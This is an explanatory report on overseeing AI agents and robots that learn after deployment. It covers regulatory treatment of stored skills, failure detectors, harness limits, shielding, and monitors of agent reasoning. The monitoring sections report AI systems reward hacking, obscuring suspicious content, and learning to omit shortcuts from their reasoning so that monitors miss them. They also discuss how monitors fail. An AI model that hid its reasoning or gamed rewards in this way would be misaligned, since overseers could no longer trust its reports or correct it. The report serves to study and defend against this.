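Suppose a program that looks for tumours in scans has to learn to read images from a new brand of scanner. The plan could name the scanner, require a test on 500 of its images, and set a minimum detection rate for both the new scanner and the old ones. If the new version failed, the manufacturer would keep the old version in use.

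The plan restores a review point without requiring the FDA to examine every update, because the agency has already reviewed the test each update must pass. But it works best for changes a manufacturer can predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that Kerstin Vokinger and colleagues have called for monitoring after approval and for standard tests while medical devices learn.

### Whether a stored skill counts as a change

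Neither the EU's definition of a substantial modification nor the FDA's guidance specifically addresses skill files that an agent writes for itself, so their general rules determine whether such a file counts as a change.

In the EU, a stored skill could count as a substantial modification, because the legal definition depends on the effects of a change and not on where the system stores it. CERRE lists changes that may affect compliance, including new tools, new data sources and revised system prompts that unlock new abilities. A skill file can have the same effect as a revised prompt. In another of CERRE's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights and cut-off for a shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same. CERRE considers this case uncertain and asks regulators for clearer guidance.

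A hiring agent might save the note "rank applicants with unbroken employment first". This could disadvantage parents who took time off, and so affect the system's compliance. If the provider had not planned for such notes, the change would probably be a substantial modification. A note about which date format to use would almost certainly not count as one.

To use the exception for learning systems, the provider would have to describe the permitted skills in advance. It could allow notes about formatting and scheduling and prohibit notes that affect rankings. It could also require the agent to process a fixed set of applications after saving each note, to show that the rankings have not changed. A broad description would let the agent learn more but be harder to assess. CERRE points out that providers can choose how much to include in the first assessment.

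The Act's rules on modifications fit general-purpose agents poorly because they compare a system with its original assessment, and a general-purpose agent may never have had one. A company that deliberately gives such an agent a high-risk purpose can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. Who is responsible is less clear if the agent begins high-risk work on its own while pursuing a broader goal, and CERRE says the current rule is not well suited to this case. The bookkeeping agent's ordinary work is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the agent could save its "bank charges" routine without triggering a new assessment.

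In the United States, whether a change to a medical device needs a new authorisation also depends mainly on its effect. A manufacturer generally needs one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as a skill that makes a program ignore small shadows near surgical clips clearly could. A change control plan could cover a narrow group of skills if the manufacturer described them and specified a test for each. A plan that let the program save any skill that proved useful would not be specific enough for the FDA's guidance.

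### Singapore's principles for agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the results of an international meeting, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principles have no legal force, but two deal directly with systems that change after approval.

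Validated deployment covers decisions to release, update or withdraw an agent. The tests and criteria should become stricter as the agent gains independence, handles more sensitive work or acquires more abilities. Developers build the tests, the organisation that uses the agent decides how much independence to allow, and outside evaluators check the agent under realistic conditions. In Amazon Web Services' approach, for example, agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose some independence after a security incident. The companion report treats approval as something to reassess while the agent operates.

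Between those decisions, runtime assurance requires that an agent's actions and accumulated state remain consistent with what the evaluators validated. A stored skill is part of that state, so the requirement covers it whether or not it legally counts as a modification. Developers should validate new information before the agent writes it to long-term memory and keep earlier copies to restore. Evaluators should check for drift independently of the agent and not rely on its reports.

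The two principles depend on each other, because a drift monitor needs the release criteria as a standard for comparison, and people need the monitor to know whether the agent still meets those criteria. Neither principle specifies how much drift is acceptable, so the organisation that uses the agent has to set the limit.

One practice in the companion report avoids part of the problem by preventing lasting learning. Tencent Cloud's Agent Runtime runs each session in its own virtual machine and clears the memory when the session ends. The next session starts from the state that testers examined, but the agent has to learn everything again. This would suit a company that uses its agent for many unrelated jobs. A bookkeeper would probably want her agent to remember a correct routine, so she would need to approve the note describing it, keep that note after the session, and let the harness clear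 the rest.

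## Detecting the failure of a new skill while it runs

Even an approved skill can fail during a job. A robot that has learned to put cups on a shelf may lose its grip on the first cup with an unusual handle, and the person who approved the skill may be in another room. A failure detector is a program that computes, at every step, a score for how likely the current attempt is to fail. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops, backs up or hands control to a person.

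Many recent detectors monitor vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements.

### Where the score comes from

A detector can use the policy's internal signals, the actions it plans, or the camera images.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, used internal signals. Before a network chooses a movement, its last layers compute a long list of numbers. In some simulated tests, these lists came to resemble one another whenever the robot was failing, whatever the task. The researchers therefore trained a small network, g, to recognise the pattern. One version of their detector adds up its judgements over time:

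s_t = Σ_{i=1…t} σ(g(e_i))

Here e_i is the list of numbers at step i, σ maps the output of g to the range from 0 to 1, and s_t is the score after t steps. The calculation takes less than a millisecond, and people only have to label each whole run as a success or a failure.

With that labelling, the training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did well until the last moment. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead compare the most suspicious moment of a failed run with that of a successful one. Their detector learns roughly when a failure began without anyone marking the time.

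Sentinel, from 2024, monitors a robot's planned actions. A robot policy usually plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel's consistency check, called STAC, measures how much the overlapping parts differ, since a policy that keeps changing its plan is probably failing. A robot can also be stuck while its plans stay consistent, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress on the task (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*).

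Plans can change for harmless reasons too. A robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, and its plans will shift abruptly when it commits to one. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, allow for this in their detector, FIPER. It draws many possible plans at once, divides the space around the robot into cells, and computes the entropy for each future step:

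E = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of plans that put the gripper in cell c. If 16 of 32 plans go left and 16 go right, each group in a single cell, the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 end up in different cells, it is 5 bits, which suggests that the policy has no clear idea of what to do. FIPER also measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. It raises an alarm only when both scores are high, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene.

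*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on images. The system learns what failure looks like from recordings of successful and failed runs. It also predicts how the scene will change if the robot makes its next few planned movements, and scores that prediction too, so it can raise an alarm before a bad movement begins. To check that the predictor used the planned movements, the researchers swapped them for movements from another run of the same task. The system's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag, so 50% is no better than guessing.

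### Setting the threshold

A score of 0.6 means little until someone knows what scores look like when all goes well. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from successful runs. The operator records the highest score in each of n successful runs and chooses a tolerated false-alarm rate, α. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these n scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

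and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a robot has completed 19 successful runs, and the two highest scores are 0.55 and 0.62. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, k is 18 and the threshold is 0.55. For 5%, k is 19 and the threshold is 0.62.

The rule guarantees that a new successful run will set off an alarm with a probability of at most α if the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. Only one of those places is above all 19 earlier scores, so the chance of a false alarm at the higher threshold is 1 in 20.

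This guarantee concerns only successful runs. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly and catch nothing. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the operator might have collected. For any one set, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10% is

0.9¹⁹ ≈ 14%.

Combining two scores also changes the guarantee on false alarms. If each score's threshold allows a 5% false-alarm rate and either score can trigger the alarm, as in ReAP, the combined rate can reach 10%. If both scores must exceed their thresholds, as in FIPER, the rate stays at or below 5%, but the detector will miss failures that show up in only one score.

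Many detectors vary the threshold over the course of a run, because a score that is normal during a difficult grasp may be a bad sign while the arm is moving across the table. This approach relies on successful runs following a similar schedule. A robot that picks up the cup on its second try falls behind that schedule and may set off an alarm even though it has recovered.

### Nineteen successful runs

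With only 18 successful runs and a tolerated rate of 5%, k is still 19, but there is no nineteenth score. The rule then sets the threshold at infinity, so the detector never raises an alarm. With n runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that a finite threshold can guarantee is 1/(n + 1).

| Successful runs | Lowest guaranteed false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
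| 99 | 1% |

When a robot first performs a skill learned from one demonstration, there are no successful runs from which to set the skill's own failure threshold. The demonstration doesn't count as a run because the policy was not carrying out the skill and produced no scores.

Collecting the runs can take much longer than teaching the skill. At GEN-1.5's average success rate of 59%, a robot would need about 32 attempts to produce 19 successes. That is manageable for a task of a few seconds, but for a ten-minute task at which the robot succeeds half the time, 19 successes would take about 38 attempts and more than six hours. Someone also has to decide which attempts succeeded and watch the robot until its detector is calibrated.

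If people already supervise the first runs, they can also use those runs as calibration data, but only if the robot stops learning in the meantime. If its earlier attempts stay in the context window, or a developer fine-tunes it after the tenth run, the later runs come from a changed policy and the earlier scores may no longer describe it. The operator would have to keep both the context and the weights constant during calibration, and calibrate again after each change.

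Even researchers often work with fewer runs than the rule requires. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each of their two real-robot tasks and set tolerated rates from 1% to 10%. Under this rule, ten runs cannot guarantee a rate below 9%.

### Borrowing runs from other tasks

A developer can instead set the threshold using successful runs pooled from tasks the robot already knows. The robot then has a working detector from its first attempt at the new task, but the guarantee no longer covers that task. The guarantee would apply only if a run of the new task were like a random draw from the pool, which is unlikely because people usually teach a robot tasks that differ from the ones it already knows.

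Even for tasks in the pool, the guarantee holds only on average across them. If ten tasks are equally common, a false-alarm rate of 5% overall could mean no false alarms on nine tasks and a 50% rate on the tenth.

Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE's threshold on familiar tasks, then counted false alarms on tasks it had not been trained on. The false alarm rate was close to the chosen rate on two of five benchmarks and above it on the other three.

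ROC-AUC measures how well SAFE's scores separate failures from successes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The version of SAFE that adds up its judgements averaged 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones across four simulated settings. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, three of them held out, it scored 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones. That was still better than every other method in the comparison.

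Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. A household robot's next skill could easily differ from its earlier ones as much as those tasks differed from one another. The real-robot figure is therefore the better guide, and it is too low to justify letting a robot run a new skill unsupervised.

Detectors that look for departures from known successful runs can do even worse on new tasks. A new skill can look unlike those runs from its first movement, even when nothing is wrong. In tests by Park and colleagues with the robot model OpenVLA, the best method of this kind had a balanced accuracy of 76% on familiar tasks and 64% on new ones. Another method's accuracy fell from 67% to 51%.

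In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to make the pool more varied by repeating familiar tasks with clutter, extra objects or reworded instructions. They use these runs to train and calibrate a SAFE-style detector. The table shows the results on a real robot with two models, π0 and π0-FAST. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

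| Detector | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The extra runs helped with both models. But with π0, a program that raised an alarm every time would have scored higher than either detector. This is partly because the F1 score gives constant alarms a high score when more than half of the runs fail, as they did here. The figures are also averages over tolerated false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, many of which nobody would choose. Even so, they give little reason to trust the detector with π0. The F1 score also doesn't measure how early an alarm comes.

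Part of this work can happen before the robot meets a new task. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real, varied runs had an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one that used only the small set of real runs for both steps. The detector generally did worse when the variations included changes such as different lighting and table textures than when they included only extra objects and rewording. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when the robot's surroundings change in arbitrary ways.

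None of the experiments tested these detectors on a robot that learns its task from a demonstration in its context window, as GEN-1.5 and S1 do. The policies either followed written instructions or had been trained for a single task. How well the detectors work on a skill learned minutes earlier is therefore still unknown.

### How early the alarm comes

An alarm is of little use if it comes after the damage is done. Researchers usually give warning time as a fraction of the length of the run, so 0.30 means 18 seconds into a one-minute run. FIPER's results show how much warning time depends on the threshold. The table gives averages over three simulated tasks and two real ones, with warning times only for the failures that FIPER caught.

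| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, varying over time | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Conformal, varying over time | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |

FIPER's main result, a balanced accuracy of 78% with a warning time of 0.30, comes from the simple threshold, which the conformal guarantee does not cover. This threshold interrupted about one in three successful runs. The time-varying conformal threshold had the same balanced accuracy, with fewer false alarms but later warnings. Both conformal thresholds still exceeded the maximum tolerated false-alarm rate of 10%, mainly because the tests included altered objects and starting positions missing from the calibration runs.

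Römer and colleagues point out that the right choice depends on the job. An early warning may be worth many false alarms in surgery but fewer in a warehouse, where a misplaced parcel does little harm and someone has to check every alarm.

Liu and colleagues compared several detectors on the same runs, using four combinations of robot model and simulated tasks. The averages below count a missed failure as a warning time of 1, so they cannot be compared with those in the previous table.

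| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 70% | 0.59 |
| FIPER | 77% | 0.60 |
| ReAP | 80% | 0.41 |

STAC, Sentinel's consistency check, could be used in three of the four settings. It warned earlier, at 0.28 on average, but its balanced accuracy was only 55%, and a detector can warn early simply by raising alarms on nearly everything. STAC also needs many sampled plans, which raised the computing time for each decision from 67 to 224 milliseconds, while ReAP's predictor added about 14 milliseconds.

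On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy at detecting failures was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. Liu and colleagues trained and calibrated it on successful and failed runs of each task, but nobody has such runs for a skill the robot has just learned. Their main comparisons do not separate familiar tasks from new ones. During the tests they recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, so the results don't show how many failures a stop would have prevented.

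Giving an alarm's time as a fraction of the run also doesn't show whether the alarm came before the mistake. If a robot drops a glass after 10% of a run, an alarm at 30% is too late. Gu and colleagues therefore had people watch recordings of failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised its alarm before that point. In one simulated setting, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to a task or starting position where the policy usually did poorly. An operator could use an alarm this early to stop the robot before it attempts the task.

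### Failures that look like success

The people who labelled Gu and colleagues' recordings found some failed runs in which the robot seemed to be doing well until it ran out of time. SAFE predicts that any detector will have difficulty with these failures. However, they do little damage, and a time limit is enough to catch them.

A robot that smoothly completes the wrong task is a more serious problem. Suppose the household robot from the earlier example watched someone put a red cup on the left shelf and inferred that it should put whatever is nearest there. The next day it grips a white plate firmly and puts it on that shelf, and its plans stay consistent throughout. Its internal signals may look normal too, because they come from the same network that inferred the wrong rule. Patel and colleagues' laundry robot made this kind of mistake when it folded the wrong part of a garment.

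Training a detector on more failures would not necessarily help, because whether the plate on the left shelf counts as a failure depends on the demonstration. ReAP's visual detector receives only camera images, so it scores the same scene the same way whatever the person asked for. SAFE's internal signals depend on the instruction, but only as the policy has interpreted it.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from Rajaprakash and colleagues, who told π0 *not* to do a familiar task in simulation. Its success rate fell from above 90% to between 50% and 60%, presumably because it often did the forbidden task anyway. Adding runs with such instructions to the detector's training data did not improve failure detection.

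A vision-language model that checks progress has a better chance, because it can compare the scene with a description of the goal. The person who taught the skill has to supply that description, because one derived from the same video the policy learned from may repeat the same wrong inference. A single sentence, such as "only cups go on the left shelf", would let the checker flag the plate. The checker would still miss requirements that nobody wrote down, such as holding the cup by its handle.

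## Limits and monitors on a software agent's actions

A robot that smoothly puts the wrong object on a shelf may never trigger a failure detector, and a bookkeeping agent can fill a ledger with wrong entries just as smoothly. People can still limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do, without having to predict what it will learn.

### Limits that the harness enforces

A language model can't open a file or make a payment by itself. It writes a request, which the harness either carries out or blocks. Learning changes only the agent's requests, no matter where the agent stores what it learned. The harness checks those requests the same way as before, as long as the agent can't edit the harness's settings.

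Sanko and Tian, who studied skills that tell agents not to ask, distinguish these enforced checks from ones that exist only because an instruction asks for them. A new skill can cancel a check that is only an instruction. It can also lead an agent to bypass an enforced check if the harness accepts options that skip it, so the harness should reject those options wherever a mistake would be serious.

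Many safeguards are only written instructions. Of the lines in skills that tighten oversight, 46.3% deal with asking for confirmation, 20.2% with consequential actions such as changing published code, and 13.8% with safeguards such as tests. If another skill contains the opposite instruction, the model has to choose which to follow.

The company that sells the bookkeeping agent could enforce several limits in the harness:

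- **Sandbox:** the agent works on a copy of the accounts, and only the bookkeeper can transfer its entries to the real ledger.
- **Permissions:** the agent can read bank statements but not change them, and can add ledger entries but not delete any.
- **Spending cap:** the harness refuses further payments once the day's total reaches $50.
- **Reversible actions:** the harness saves the ledger before each session and holds outgoing emails for an hour, so that someone can cancel them.

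A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose before anyone notices a problem. With a cap of $50 a day and a review every seven days, the agent can misspend at most $350. The cap has to cover the whole account, because ten copies of the agent with separate caps could misspend $3,500.

None of these limits ensures that the agent's work is correct. The agent can still post every leftover amount as "bank charges" without exceeding its permissions. The harness could also ask a person to approve each entry, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

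### Shielding

Actions that each pass a safety check can still cause harm in combination. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed a way to look ahead when checking a learning agent's actions. Before the agent starts, a program works out the situations in which a safety rule can still be kept, whatever happens next. While the agent runs, a shield blocks any action that would lead out of those situations and leaves all other choices to the agent.

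The paper's example is a controller that learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank efficiently. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Once opened, the inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds and can let in 2 litres a second. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield blocks it from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

The same method can protect files. Suppose an agent tidies a company's folders, and copies of an invoice can be in Documents, a backup folder or a temporary folder. At each step the agent can copy the invoice to a folder, delete it from one, or do nothing. The computer may empty the temporary folder at any time. The owner requires that at least one copy always exist.

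A state s is the set of folders that contain a copy. There are eight states, and the rule holds in seven of them, which form the starting set W_0. The program then repeatedly removes states from which the agent might be unable to keep the rule:

W_{i+1} = { s in W_i : for every event e, some action a gives next(s, e, a) in W_i }

Just before the agent acts, the computer either empties the temporary folder or leaves it alone, and e denotes which of these it does. The first round removes the state in which the only copy is in the temporary folder, because the computer could delete that copy before the agent acts. The second round removes nothing, so six states remain. The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these six.

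Suppose the agent is rewarded for having fewer files in Documents and learns a quick routine to achieve that. The table compares the shield with a simpler check, which allows a deletion whenever another copy of the file exists.

| Step | Copies left without a shield | Simple check | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies the invoice to the temporary folder | Documents, temporary | Allows | Allows |
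| Agent deletes it from Documents | Temporary | Allows | Blocks |
| Computer empties the temporary folder | None | Nothing to check | Invoice is still in Documents |

Both of the agent's steps pass the simple check, and the invoice is lost. The shield blocks the deletion because the only remaining copy would be in a place where the computer might delete it. If the agent had first copied the invoice to the backup folder, the shield would have allowed the same deletion.

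The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the shield blocks this deletion no matter how recently the agent learned its routine.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to an agent. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second way suits language-model agents better, because nobody can list every command they might write. It also works with an agent that has finished training. An agent may keep making unsafe choices even if it is penalized for each one, so the shield has to stay on after learning ends.

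### What a shield needs

To compute a shield, someone has to state the rule in terms of things a program can observe, and also describe everything the environment might do, though this description can be coarse. For the water tank, it consisted mainly of the possible flow rates, and the program had to search only 602 states. Nobody can write such a short description of an office computer with internet access, other users and dozens of programs.

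If the description is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a colleague sets the backup folder to mirror Documents, so that deleting a file from one also deletes it from the other. The shield would still allow the agent to delete the invoice from Documents, because the shield's model treats the two folders as independent.

The shield also has to predict what a command will do. The effect of a command to delete an invoice is clear, but a command to run a script might delete the invoice too. Some important rules are hard to check. To enforce "post every fee to the right account", the shield would need a way to determine the right account for each fee, which is what the bookkeeper wants the agent to work out.

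Shielding is therefore most useful for small, well-understood parts of a software agent's work, such as deleting files or making payments. For the rest, developers have to use methods that require less information but offer weaker guarantees.

### Rule lists and learned budgets

Many coding agents use simpler rules. Sanko and Tian list approval prompts, permission modes, lists of allowed and forbidden commands, and hooks, which are checks that the harness runs automatically at certain points. A typical rule specifies an action and whether the harness should allow it, refuse it or ask a person. For example, the harness might ask before any payment above $100. Someone can write such a rule in a minute, without a model of the computer.

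A rule that looks only at the current action can't detect a harmful combination of actions. An agent that is allowed to read the payroll file and send emails can email the payroll to a stranger. The harness can prevent this by recording when the agent opens the payroll file and then blocking emails to outside addresses for the rest of the session. Someone still has to think of the combination in advance, whereas a shield computes dangerous combinations from the rule and the model.

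It is also possible to train the agent itself to be careful. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a cost as well as a reward after each action, and a cost budget δ for each trial. Training looks for the weights that maximise

E[ Σ_k G_k ], subject to E[C_k] ≤ δ for every trial k,

where G_k is the total reward in trial k, C_k is the total cost, and E means the expected value. The agent also receives a target for the cost still to come, which starts at δ in each trial. After training, the agent adapts to a new task in its context window, from costs as well as rewards.

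In one test, the agent had to find a goal on a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles, without being able to see the goal or the obstacles. Each step onto an obstacle added one penalty point, and the agent had a limit on penalty points. The obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in the test, so the agent could not simply repeat a familiar route. Over successive trials it earned more reward with fewer penalty points, and a higher limit led to more reward. Simulated robots showed the same pattern, and nearly all trials stayed within the limit.

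A learned budget is weaker than a spending cap because it limits only the expected cost. If an agent costs nothing in 99 trials and 1,000 in the hundredth, its average cost is 10 per trial. A harness with a cap of 10 would have stopped the agent early in the hundredth trial. The agent also has to hit an obstacle to learn where it is, which is acceptable on a simulated grid but not when the agent is handling a company's payroll. Moeini and colleagues note that their method does not eliminate risk and recommend using it alongside human oversight and other safety mechanisms.

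Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a correction that responds directly to overspending. A part of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action a, and the agent's usual probabilities π(a) change to

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · e^(−λ ĉ(a)).

The multiplier λ starts at zero, rises after a trial that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. Suppose an agent would normally choose a risky action 80% of the time and a safer one 20% of the time, and that their predicted costs are 1 and 0. With λ at 2, the probability of the risky action falls to 35%. A shield that classified the action as unsafe would reduce that probability to zero.

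In five simulated environments, this correction lowered the average cost, but it also lowered the final reward in four of them. Kwon and colleagues state that the correction does not guarantee that the agent stays within its budget. Because it predicts only the cost of the next step, it could also miss the danger in the invoice example, where the loss comes after the deletion.

A developer can train an agent to keep its costs low and also enforce a cap on those costs. The trained agent will reach the cap less often, and the cap will hold when the training fails.

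### Monitors that read actions and reasoning

A monitor may detect the "bank charges" routine, even though permissions can't easily prevent it. For software agents, the monitor is often another language model that reads a record of the agent's work and flags anything suspicious.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which can greatly help the monitor. For example, a $12.40 ledger entry for "bank charges" looks ordinary on its own, but suspicious if the agent has just written that three lines don't match and that posting them as bank charges will bring the count of unmatched lines to zero.

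OpenAI uses a monitor for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor normally receives the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. People see only the interactions that appear problematic. Less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups.

The monitor can also reveal faults in people's instructions. In one case, an agent tried to obscure suspicious content before it switched to an approach that stayed within its constraints. OpenAI found that the wording of its developer prompt had encouraged this. Rewording the prompt made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

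OpenAI completes these reviews within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction and is aiming for near real time. A half-hour delay still allows an incident to be investigated, but it is often too long to prevent one. By the time a monitor reported on the bookkeeping agent's practice session, the agent could have processed months' worth of real transactions. The delay would matter much less if the harness kept the entries as drafts until the review was complete.

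Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report also lists automatic offline monitoring of the company's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Offline monitoring checks records of the agent's work and does not intervene while the agent acts. The report separately lists monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Even a monitor that takes several minutes to check a pull request can find a problem before the change takes effect.

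### Missed cases and false alarms

Coverage measures how much work a monitor reads, not how many problems it finds. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees raised independently, and others they had not. This is a good sign, but people report only what they notice, and they are unlikely to notice a shortcut whose result looks correct.

A monitor's false alarms are easier to count than its misses because people can examine each sample it flags. During the training of one OpenAI reasoning model, a monitor looking for signs of self-awareness flagged only a few hundred samples, and most were false alarms. Some of the flagged reasoning merely contained phrases such as "As chatgpt, I need to".

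Most alarms can be false even when a monitor is fairly accurate, because serious problems are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sessions contain a harmful shortcut, and that the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

Only about one alarm in twelve is real, and the monitor misses ten harmful sessions. If it also failed to read 0.1% of all sessions, and those were no riskier than the rest, it would miss only about 0.1 more harmful sessions. In this example, a laboratory would gain far less from raising coverage from 99.9% to 100% than from improving detection.

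To estimate how many problems a monitor misses, people have to look for them in sessions it did not flag. They could check a random sample of results without relying on the agent's reasoning, for instance by comparing ledger entries with the card processor's statements.

### Google's accidental penalty

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is useful only if the agent continues to write about what it is doing. Training can accidentally discourage this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less, but did not necessarily take fewer.

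Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng's *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes an analysis of a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

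The 61% fall was in the use of certain terms, not in the number of shortcuts. If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in actual shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that relied only on the model's reasoning would have had little chance of catching any of the silent ones.

Training could produce this result without the model planning it. Suppose a successful shortcut earns a reward of 1, but only 0.5 if the model mentions it, and that training repeats attempts in proportion to their rewards. The ratio of unmentioned to mentioned shortcuts then doubles each round. If unmentioned shortcuts start at 11.2% of the total, they would reach 20% after one round and 34% after two. These rewards are invented, but the example shows how penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts can favour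 silence without making shortcuts less common.

Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the runs were small. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

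Avoiding this penalty is not enough to keep reasoning informative. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty, a common part of training that keeps a model's outputs close to those of an earlier version, learned to take shortcuts while writing as if they were solving the problem. But the models trained without it, whose reasoning discussed the shortcuts, showed more misalignment in other tests. Readable reasoning makes bad behaviour easier to find, but it is not evidence that a model behaves well.

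Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because there was no benchmark for it yet.

Some reasoning may never appear in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, describes recurrent depth, a technique that OpenAI planned to use in its Astra model. A network that uses this technique generally runs its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. A monitor cannot read those extra steps as text, so it has to rely more on the agent's actions and their results.

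### Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of learning

An agent that learns after release might also learn to leave things out of its reasoning, possibly within a single session. If the harness puts the monitor's verdicts into the context window, or lowers the reward when the monitor flags the agent's reasoning, the agent has a record of which wording led to a flag. After a few trials, it could stop mentioning a shortcut but keep using it. This is an inference from what happened when penalties changed a model's weights, and Google's run did not test learning in the context window.

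The same concern applies to stored lessons. An agent might save a note that a certain explanation leads to rejection, and later sessions would start with that note. A developer who trains the next model on unflagged transcripts could also favour silent shortcuts. With the shares at the start of Google's run, 112 of every 1,000 shortcuts would be silent. If the monitor flagged all the others and the developer removed them, the training data would contain far fewer shortcuts, but all of them would be silent. The developer should therefore also check the results in the remaining transcripts.

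The harness has to notify the agent when it refuses an action. Otherwise the agent may, for example, record a refused payment as made. The harness can also report the fixed rule behind the refusal, such as a $100 limit, because an agent that learns to stay under the limit is doing what the owner wants. A monitor's verdict is less suitable as feedback because it is only an estimate, and an agent that learns from it may learn which bad actions the monitor fails to flag.

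The harness can instead send the verdicts to a log that the agent cannot read and that nobody uses as a reward. When the bookkeeper corrects her agent, she can point to the ledger and tell the agent to split each deposit into sales and fee, without mentioning what it wrote in its reasoning. But the agent then gets less feedback and may repeat a mistake until she notices it in the accounts.

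## What human reviewers can keep up with

If an agent stores 40 skills a day and each takes six minutes to review, a reviewer needs four hours a day to keep up. If the agent starts storing 80 a day and the reviewer still has only four hours, the backlog grows by 40 skills a day. After 20 working days, 800 skills are waiting, and a skill that joins the queue then will wait another 20 working days for review.

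A reviewer can save time by having a program sort the skills by risk. Suppose 4 of the day's 80 skills are harmful, and she recognises a harmful skill 80% of the time when she reads it. The program marks 16 skills as high-risk, including 3 of the 4 harmful ones.

| What she reads each day | Time | Harmful skills found | Harmful skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 skills at random | 4 h | 1.6 | 2.4 |
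| The 16 high-risk skills | 1 h 36 min | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| The 16 high-risk skills and 24 others at random | 4 h | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With sorting, the reviewer finds more harmful skills in less than half the time. Reading some of the others adds little to the daily count, but without it she would never learn what the program misses. Even under the best of these schedules, 26 harmful skills get through in 20 working days.

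The 80% is the most doubtful number in this calculation. Studies of people who oversee agents suggest that it is often much lower.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work at least weekly. They found four forms of oversight.

Developers set limits beforehand, for example by listing things the agent must never delete, although some kept the default settings. They also worked with the agent to plan an approach and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely monitored the agent live, and most never sought out its reasoning. When they noticed a problem midway, redirecting the agent often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

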